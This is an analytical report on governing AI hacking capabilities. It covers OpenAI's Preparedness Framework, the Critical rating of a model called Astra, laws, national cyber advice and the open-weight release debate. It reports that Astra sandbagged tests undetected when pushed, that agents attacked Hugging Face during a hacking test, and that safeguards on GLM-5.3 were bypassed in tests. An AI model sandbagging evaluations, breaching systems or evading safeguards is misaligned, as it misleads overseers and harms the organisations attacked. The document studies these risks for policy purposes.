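A model reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

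Words such as "many" and "reasonably" leave a lot to judgement. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's top leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### The categories OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tracks a category only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
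- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the level defined above.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or with that little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI also keeps a list of research categories for capabilities that fail at least one criterion but could still contribute to severe harm. The table shows each category's status after the April 2025 revision.

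| Category | Status | Main concern or reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Novices could create known weapons |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Attackers could automate and scale up their work |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Progress could become too fast to oversee |
| Long-range autonomy | Research | OpenAI's account of the threat is immature |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research | OpenAI's account of the threat is immature |
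| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests) | Research | Test results could become meaningless |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | Other protections could stop working |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research | A full study would need classified information |
| Persuasion | Dropped | OpenAI says it doesn't fit the criteria |

Under these criteria, a risk that is hard to measure can get fewer safeguards than a smaller one that is easy to measure. OpenAI moved the nuclear category to research, for example, largely because outsiders can't study it properly, which has little to do with how much harm a nuclear weapon would do.

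Critics often object that such lists draw effort away from the risks they leave out. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks. Persuasion is the clearest example relevant to security. Both expert surveys described earlier ranked impersonation first, but none of OpenAI's thresholds covers it. OpenAI's definition of harm would probably exclude it anyway, since even $100 billion of damage would require 4,000 frauds as large as the $25 million one in Hong Kong.

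OpenAI replies that persuasion needs society-wide solutions. To address the risk, it also bans political manipulation and investigates misuse of its products. This answer is reasonable for a category with no agreed test, because a threshold that nobody can measure can't trigger any action. It is less convincing for ordinary fraud and hacking, where Jackson and colleagues warn that harm can grow steadily without any one model crossing a threshold.

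### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI had to apply its upper threshold for the first time in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored it for risky actions, and paused any work on it that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

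On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

Whether OpenAI fully met its own duty to halt is debatable. It paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Arguably, the duty didn't apply while Critical ability was only suspected, or the new controls were the standard the framework called for. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was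 still planning the update when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026.

Writing the standard so late let engineers design safeguards around a real model. But it also meant that the company already knew how much delay each requirement would cause when it decided what counted as enough.

The attack on Hugging Face in July had exposed a different gap. The agents involved were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs. It now monitors every training run and test in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself, so attaching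 a duty to a category can add substantially to the computing power a developer needs.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have a 36% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers to detect abuse and checks suspicious accounts more closely.

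### When a model passes a threshold unnoticed

A model can cross a threshold before any test detects it, because developers test only at intervals and a test can be too easy, too narrow or already present in the training data. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark of hacking skill, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the answers, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

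A model may distort test results by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra did this without being noticed when testers pushed it to. OpenAI found this only in tests that encouraged evasion, and Astra otherwise respected security limits better than its predecessor. Even so, a low score from a model that can hide its abilities is weaker evidence of safety than a low score from one that can't.

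The best reply to this objection is to act before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI treats every test result as a minimum for what a model can do, and in its August announcement it applied extra controls more than three weeks before confirming the rating. A developer can also set an alert level below the real threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 40-hour time horizon and the developer tests every six months. At AISI's faster doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon grows about 2.4-fold between tests, so the alert should be set at roughly 17 hours. At the slower doubling time of 8 months, 24 hours would be low enough. Developers don't define their hacking thresholds this way, but the calculation shows how relying on an outdated trend can make a safety margin too small.

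An outside test later gave some support to OpenAI's ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never solved AISI's Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Two models are too few to validate a threshold, but OpenAI and the government testers both found a large difference between them.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat hacking

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the hacking threshold if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to what a government wants to know than OpenAI's list of tasks, but it is harder to test because somebody has to estimate what attackers would do with the help. Google DeepMind also uses alert levels, and in 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the one for hacking without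 reaching the threshold itself.

Anthropic was slower to formalise this category. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no threshold for particular safeguards. The company still restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of the model's hacking skill. A developer can therefore act on a category without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have little basis for predicting what it will do next time.

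Anthropic has also changed how its whole policy works. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since July, has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review.

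Because of these differences, a model could cross Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's, and crossing either one would not oblige Anthropic to act. The rules also change quickly. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

### Risk lists in law

Lawmakers have borrowed heavily from these company frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's.

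| Security category | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People using AI for large cyberattacks | Included | Omitted if people meaningfully supervise the model | As in California |
| AI carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised | Included | Included | Included |
| A model evading human control | Included | Included | Included |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Included | Included | Included |
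| Large-scale manipulation of people | Included | Omitted | Omitted |
| Theft of the model | A separate security duty | A separate security duty | A separate security duty |
| Prompt injection and data poisoning | Omitted as a category | Omitted | Omitted |

The first row matters most for forecasting. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A similar attack could cause billions of dollars of damage and still fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, because the model didn't act alone. Under the EU Code, it would count as cyber offence, which includes making attacks easier for people to carry out.

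The last row reflects a difference in how people sort the risks. Rescorla groups security risks by where they come from: users, the companies that supply models, or outside systems and data. A malicious e-mail that hijacks an assistant belongs in the third group. The legal lists group risks mainly by the harm that follows, so they cover such an e-mail only if it leads to a disaster. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers data poisoning and adversarial examples, but for systems the Act classes as high-risk rather than for general-purpose models.

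The laws also set a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI does. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would far exceed California's threshold but still be well short of OpenAI's. The Medicare break-in would be below both, though it could still be evidence of a larger risk.

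Companies large enough to fall under these laws must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California generally allows 15 days for a report and New York 72 hours, while the EU Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. The laws mostly leave developers to set their own capability thresholds.

Three major federal proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, but none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in their powers:

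- **FRONTIER Act:** it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** this draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The liability rule fits the Medicare case most closely because it applies even if no one intended harm. The effect of the bills' powers to block "dangerous" models will be hard to predict until a regulator decides which abilities count as dangerous.

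### Who chooses the categories

If company frameworks are the basis for the law, developers have partly chosen the categories that regulators will judge them by, and they have an incentive to leave out risks that would delay a product. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

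Internal checks may also be weaker than they look from outside. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports a *Financial Times* claim that in July OpenAI disbanded the team behind its framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't easily check which account is right, even though the value of the thresholds depends on who runs the tests.

Lawmakers can make a company address a risk it had dropped, but that doesn't by itself produce a test for the risk. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list, then a year later included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU and California rules. OpenAI divides hacking, weapons and loss of control into three tiers each, but so far it has no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release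 suits this risk better than testing beforehand.

Even a complete list of risks may not be enough. METR publishes a template that companies can adapt for EU compliance. The August 2025 version (METR, 2025) covers the EU's four risks and adds a search for others, which sensibly guards against gaps. But with the November version, METR warned that it didn't believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

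Better government testing would help more than longer lists of risk categories. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that agencies be able to evaluate claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. AISI already does some of this evaluation for hacking. Most other categories lack a comparable independent measure, so their thresholds still depend mostly on developers' own claims.

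### Dividing the work of defence

FAS treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Capability thresholds mainly limit the threat, by controlling what models can do and who can use them. Most organisations have no influence over that, but they can reduce their own vulnerability. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which the agency published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is meant to help them do so. It divides the work into three areas:

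- **Secure:** protect the organisation's own AI systems.
- **Defend:** use AI to improve ordinary cyber defence.
- **Thwart:** prepare for attackers who use AI.

NIST applies the 106 outcomes in its existing Cybersecurity Framework to each area. These outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of equipment or training staff, fall under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each outcome, NIST explains what AI changes and proposes a priority of high, moderate or foundational in each area. An organisation then decides which of its staff are responsible. The next table uses a hypothetical hospital to show how one function leads to different work in each area.

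| Function | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect | Limit which patient files an assistant can open | Let AI suggest which software to update first | Train staff to check urgent payment requests by phone |
| Detect | Watch for unusual actions by the assistant | Use AI to sort thousands of security alerts | Look for intrusions that move faster than a person could |
| Respond | Cut off the assistant's access | Have AI draft a timeline of the incident | Isolate machines quickly, without waiting for a meeting |

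A hospital can use this division more easily than a capability threshold, because it can assign each cell to someone. The areas can also conflict. An AI tool that sorts alerts helps with "Defend", but it also adds to the attack surface that "Secure" is meant to reduce, because it reads text that an attacker may have written. The team that buys the tool should therefore work with the team that protects it.

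"Secure" corresponds to AI as a target and "Thwart" to AI as an attacker's tool. A breach by an agent that no attacker is directing is harder to classify. It belongs under "Secure" for the organisation running the agent, but the agency whose portal the agent enters would probably deal with it under "Thwart", even though no adversary planned the intrusion. The same defences should help in either case, so the overlap affects incident counts more than prevention.

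### British advice in 2026

In April 2026, British ministers sent business leaders an open letter arguing that organisations needed to improve their defences sooner, citing AISI's evidence that AI's hacking skills were improving faster than it had previously estimated. The ministers urged boards to take responsibility for cyber security and get the basics right, for example through Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification.

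The warnings grew more urgent in June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, said AI would transform cyber operations within months rather than years. In September, NCSC official Dave Chismon argued that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

On 1 December, after models solved Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to reconsider their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports its view that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. The agency expects open-weight models to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. It advised organisations to:

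1. Disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet, and update the rest within hours rather than days.
2. Replace or remove internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor.
3. Strengthen everything else, with better login protection, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents.

The NCSC warned against treating the test result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet official security standards. That phrase isn't on the probability yardstick and could cover anything from below 50% to about 75%.

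Officials had still not seen attacks rise as fast as the discovery of flaws, so businesses might reasonably question spending money now. One reason to spend it is that the basic measures also help against human attackers, so they would be worth having even if the forecast were wrong. Updating software within hours is harder to justify this way, because a rushed update can break a system that a hospital or factory depends on. It makes most sense for systems exposed to the internet, which the NCSC emphasised.

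Organisations can also update an old assessment by redoing only the parts that AI has changed. Suppose a company decided in 2025 to keep an outdated server because only a skilled team could break into it, and few such teams would bother. Cheap, capable models undermine both assumptions, so the company should estimate the likelihood again. Its estimate of the damage from a break-in may still be sound, unless it assumed staff would have days to notice an intruder.

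## Using forecasts to argue about publication and model access

Most organisations can respond to a forecast only by improving their defences. AI developers can also try to keep a dangerous capability away from attackers by withholding research, delaying a model or limiting who can use it. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. **Capability:** AI will soon be able to do something dangerous.
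2. **Attacker advantage:** for some period, this will help attackers more than defenders.
3. **Delay:** restricting access will keep the capability from attackers for at least part of that period.
4. **Cost:** the delay is worth more than what legitimate users lose by it.

Different forecasts support different premises.

| Premise | Forecasts that bear on it | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
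| Capability | Time horizons and cyber ranges | Whether the skill works against defended networks |
| Attacker advantage | Uplift ratings, expert rankings and attack pathways | How much defenders gain from the same model |
| Delay | Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones | Theft, illegal resale and other developers making the same advance |
| Cost | Models of expected losses | What defenders would do with the extra time |

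The evidence is strongest for the first premise and gets weaker after that. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the first three, given the ones before it, should be only 51% sure that a restriction would delay attackers when it matters. That could still justify restricting a model if the possible harm is large and the delay has few drawbacks, so the dispute often depends on the fourth premise, for which there are hardly any forecasts.

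A high place in an expert ranking doesn't justify a restriction either. Experts in both surveys ranked impersonation first, but criminals already have the tools for it, so withholding one more voice-cloning model would delay very few of them.

### Sharing less research, and GPT-2

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues asked AI researchers to explore several ways of being less open:

- **Pre-publication risk assessment:** researchers consider how others could misuse a result before deciding how much to publish.
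- **Central access:** a provider lets customers use a system without giving them its technical details.
- **Selective sharing:** researchers give some results only to organisations that meet standards for security and ethics.

Their example of selective sharing was offensive hacking research that trusted organisations could use to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview in a very similar way eight years later.

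Brundage and colleagues doubted the third premise. They thought limiting the spread of code was unlikely to succeed fully, because some people wouldn't comply and well-resourced attackers could steal the code. They also asked how central access could last once more people had the computing power to run AI themselves. They were more hopeful about reducing the risk from less capable attackers, though mainly through better security, responsible disclosure and greater awareness among policymakers.

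OpenAI tested some of these ideas a year later with GPT-2, the text generator in the news during the UCL workshop. On 14 February 2019, it announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August while working with outside researchers to study the risks, then released the full model on 5 November.

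Some of their findings supported the fears. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave text from the full GPT-2 model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too inaccurate to rely on alone. However, by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

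Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of preventing academics from checking its claims. The delay also had a limited effect. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. By then OpenAI had released a version that scored 6.72 for credibility, so a propagandist would have gained very little from access to the full model.

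Other researchers argued that openness would help defenders. Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a fake news generator, and reported in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy compared with 73% for the next best detector.

The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, because no wave of abuse followed the full release. OpenAI was right about the category of harm, though, since covert propaganda campaigns used its much stronger models a few years later. So a forecast can be correct about a category of harm and still be a poor reason to withhold a particular model.

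OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment, and as an experiment it was fairly cheap. The full model was public within nine months.

### The marginal risk framework

The GPT-2 dispute was partly about what to compare the model with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure for an open-weight model is its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and closed models allow. They propose six steps for assessing marginal risk and apply them to several kinds of misuse. The table shows their assessment of one kind, the automated search for software flaws, as of February 2024.

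| Step | Question | Answer in early 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identify the threat | Who would do what? | Anyone from lone hackers to states could automate the search for flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | What can attackers do without open-weight models? | They already have free tools for finding flaws, and need only one that works |
| 3. Existing defences | What stops them now? | Layers of protection, defenders' own scans, and rewards for people who report flaws |
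| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What do open-weight models add? | No known case of attackers successfully using them this way |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Yes, because the same models improve their scanning tools |
| 6. Assumptions | What could change the answer? | Defenders might lose their better access to tools, or fail to use them |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk in this category was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without a person's consent, where open-weight models had already caused clear harm and good defences were hard to find. The framework therefore doesn't always favour openness, but it requires more evidence than most researchers had provided. Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven earlier studies they checked.

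They also compare open-weight models with closed ones at the fourth step. The provider of a closed model can monitor its use, but a request to find flaws in a program may come from the program's owner or from an attacker. If the provider can't tell them apart, keeping the model closed protects less than it seems to.

### Applying the framework to GLM-5.3

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access during that time. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI thought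 this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

The threat is now broader because GLM-5.3 can build working exploits as well as find flaws. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assessing different cyber threats together, so exploit building needs a separate assessment at each remaining step.

**Existing risk** was higher than in 2024. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could find many of the same bugs as Mythos without such a model. OpenAI had also made its specialised hacking model more permissive in June. But finding a bug takes less skill than turning it into an attack, so these comparisons probably understate what GLM-5.3 added for a novice.

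**Existing defences** include the safeguards on closed models. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

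Evidence of marginal risk is mixed. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Irregular found a larger gap between GLM-5.3 and the leading models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open-weight model but behind the best closed ones.

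By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does weaken the prediction of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and attacks with privately run models are hard to attribute.

**Ease of defence** depends on how fast people can fix flaws. Z.ai released a scanning service called OpenVuln alongside GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes the model as a potential gift to companies that want a cheaper way to find their own flaws, but those companies still have to fix what they find.

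In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools. This still holds for organisations with access to restricted models, but most others have to use the same public models as attackers.

It is therefore no longer safe to answer "low" for exploit building. GLM-5.3 adds a real risk compared with a well-guarded closed model, though nobody has good evidence of how large that risk is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open-weight models with such baselines. It also recommends setting explicit triggers for new evaluations, because users can retrain a model after its release and weaken its protections.

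The framework has another weakness when developers release models often. Now that GLM-5.3 is downloadable, an equally capable open-weight model would add almost no risk, and a slightly better one would add only a little. If five releases each raise expected losses by 10%, assessors can fairly call each model's marginal risk small, even though expected losses have risen by 61% in total. Assessors can avoid this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

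Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the risk with the benefits. It also covers only known kinds of misuse.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Over seven months, their committees had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

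The report combines three risks that need different forecasts. Attackers can use the models, the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, and American companies may come to depend on suppliers who answer to Beijing. On the third risk, the chairs compare the models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

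The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives two main pieces of evidence about attacks. The first is that GLM-5.3 is similar to Mythos Preview. The report uses this to argue that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. The two models came out about five months apart, which fits AISI's July estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag, so their similarity is better evidence that the lag is short than that it has collapsed.

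The second is a series of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are stronger evidence of real harm than any test result, but they don't establish marginal risk. Investigators would still need to estimate whether the attacker could have succeeded with older tools or a closed model.

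Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairs warned that removing Chinese open-weight models later would take years, and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This could reduce dependence on the models and the danger of hidden behaviour, but it would not delay attackers, who can download the weights from anywhere and do not rely on federal contracts.

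The report says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models and copy their abilities. If this copying explains much of their progress, the proposal to stop it could delay the spread of new capabilities. The report's claim about copying therefore matters more to the third premise than its claims about which companies use the models.

The chairs also want competitive American open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill with a similar aim. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. An American model would ease the worry about dependence on Beijing. The proposal makes sense as industrial policy, but it wouldn't restrict access to hacking capabilities, because attackers could also download the American model if it were equally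 capable.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced the decision earlier than Z.ai and restricted access for much longer. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gives access to selected defenders, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

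Its reasons follow the four premises closely:

- **Capability:** Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.
- **Attacker advantage:** attackers could exploit such flaws before anyone fixed them.
- **Delay:** rivals would soon have similar models, but defenders could use the time until then.
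- **Cost:** Anthropic wanted to offer models this capable to everyone eventually, but first needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

The first premise had unusually good support because it was no longer a forecast. Anthropic had found the flaws, and the software's owners could confirm them. Simon Willison, an independent developer who had no part in the decision, thought it was justified, as the title of Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, shows.

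One objection is that access was unequal. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's approach and argued that open-source developers and small security teams also need advanced tools. Anthropic's own figures support the objection. By June, Anthropic had extended the programme to about 200 organisations, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

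These numbers overstate the inequality for widely used software. If the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. But a small hospital with a custom booking system gets no help from that, and would have to find the system's flaws with a weaker model.

A second objection concerns commercial interests. Tech Jack Solutions asks who governs a coalition whose members also compete with each other. A partner that can secure its products months before its rivals has a sales advantage. Anthropic benefits too, because warning that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises it. Partners also pay Anthropic $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits run out. The warning could still be true, and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model. But these interests are a good reason for an outside party to decide who gets access,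 and Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

Others thought that withholding the best model from the public did little about the models criminals actually use. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, worries more about open-weight models, because criminals could run them privately and manage teams of hacking agents through a whole intrusion. CAISI, a US government testing centre, estimated in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was about four months behind closed ones at hacking, in line with AISI's estimate.

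### What the head start achieved

By June 2026, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Z.ai had released the weights of the first comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, by early September, about three months after the prediction and nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

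Defenders had a head start of about five months, and its value depends on how many flaws they fixed. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Suppose partners found 1,000 flaws that attackers could later find with a public model. At 150 repairs a month, 250 flaws would remain after five months, but at 40 repairs a month, 800 would. Defenders would fix almost four times as many flaws in the first case.

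These numbers are invented because public figures mostly count flaws found, which isn't the figure that matters. A fix also protects only people who install it, and publishing it can put users who delay at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws over the following months. Months later, British officials had still not seen attacks rise as fast as discoveries of flaws.

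That could mean the head start helped, or that attackers would have been slow to adopt the new models anyway. The same ambiguity arose with GPT-2. To resolve it, investigators could count how many of the flaws used in later attacks Anthropic's partners had found first, and how many the victims had failed to patch.

Anthropic widened access further on 6 October, when it introduced three tiers for security professionals who pass its checks. This turned a temporary restriction on one model into a standing system for deciding who may use advanced hacking abilities. Existing partners moved into one of the tiers, which also cover newer models.

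### The best cases for openness and for delay

The first argument for openness is that it equips more defenders. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that the best defences would go first to governments and large companies, leaving out small businesses, poorer states and individuals. An open-weight model gives all these groups the same tool. They can run it on their own machines, which matters to a bank or hospital that can't send its data or source code to another company.

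Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Researchers can study a model without the developer's filters, repeat an experiment after the company has retired the product, and check claims about danger that they would otherwise have to take on the developer's word. Critics of OpenAI made this last point about GPT-2, and the commercial stakes are much higher now. Variety also helps security, because if most products depend on one closed model, a single flaw in it can affect them all. Kapoor and colleagues caution that some research needs the training data as well as the weights.

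Restricting access to a model also carries a security risk, because the most capable states may steal the model or build their own. If they do, the restriction hurts weaker defenders most.

The argument for delay is that a developer can release a model's weights later but can't take them back. If a five-month delay proves unnecessary, users have lost five months of access, but if the released model proves dangerous, attackers keep their copies permanently. The House report says that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs only a few thousand dollars in computing power. Attackers also need just one working flaw, while defenders have to find and fix many and then distribute the repairs.

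A delay can also preserve some benefits of openness. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) consider other ways to achieve the aims of open release. For instance, a developer could give independent researchers deep access to a model without publishing its weights.

The case for delay seems stronger when no open-weight model has the capability yet and defenders have specific repairs to make in the meantime. It gets much weaker once comparable weights are public. By December 2026, open-weight models had largely matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, so withholding that model from ordinary defenders was hard to justify on these grounds. For models that could solve AISI's Zero Energy network, delay could probably still give defenders a few months.

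Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough to test safeguards but too short for most organisations to repair much. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that the release lent credibility to both sides of the debate. Z.ai showed that an open-weight developer could take precautions, but they mostly ended when the weights became public.

### Resilience as the neglected defence

Both sides of this debate focus on who can access the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever developers do. They call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time but criticise people who rely on slower progress as the main way to stay safe.

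*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a related argument two years earlier. It sorts the possible responses into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For a break-in at a water company, these could mean taking a control system off the internet, detecting the intruder, and keeping pumps that staff can run by hand.

The argument for resilience depends on fewer forecasts. Manual pumps, like the basic security measures the NCSC recommends, are useful whatever model the attacker has, and they are also useful if an agent breaks in on its own.

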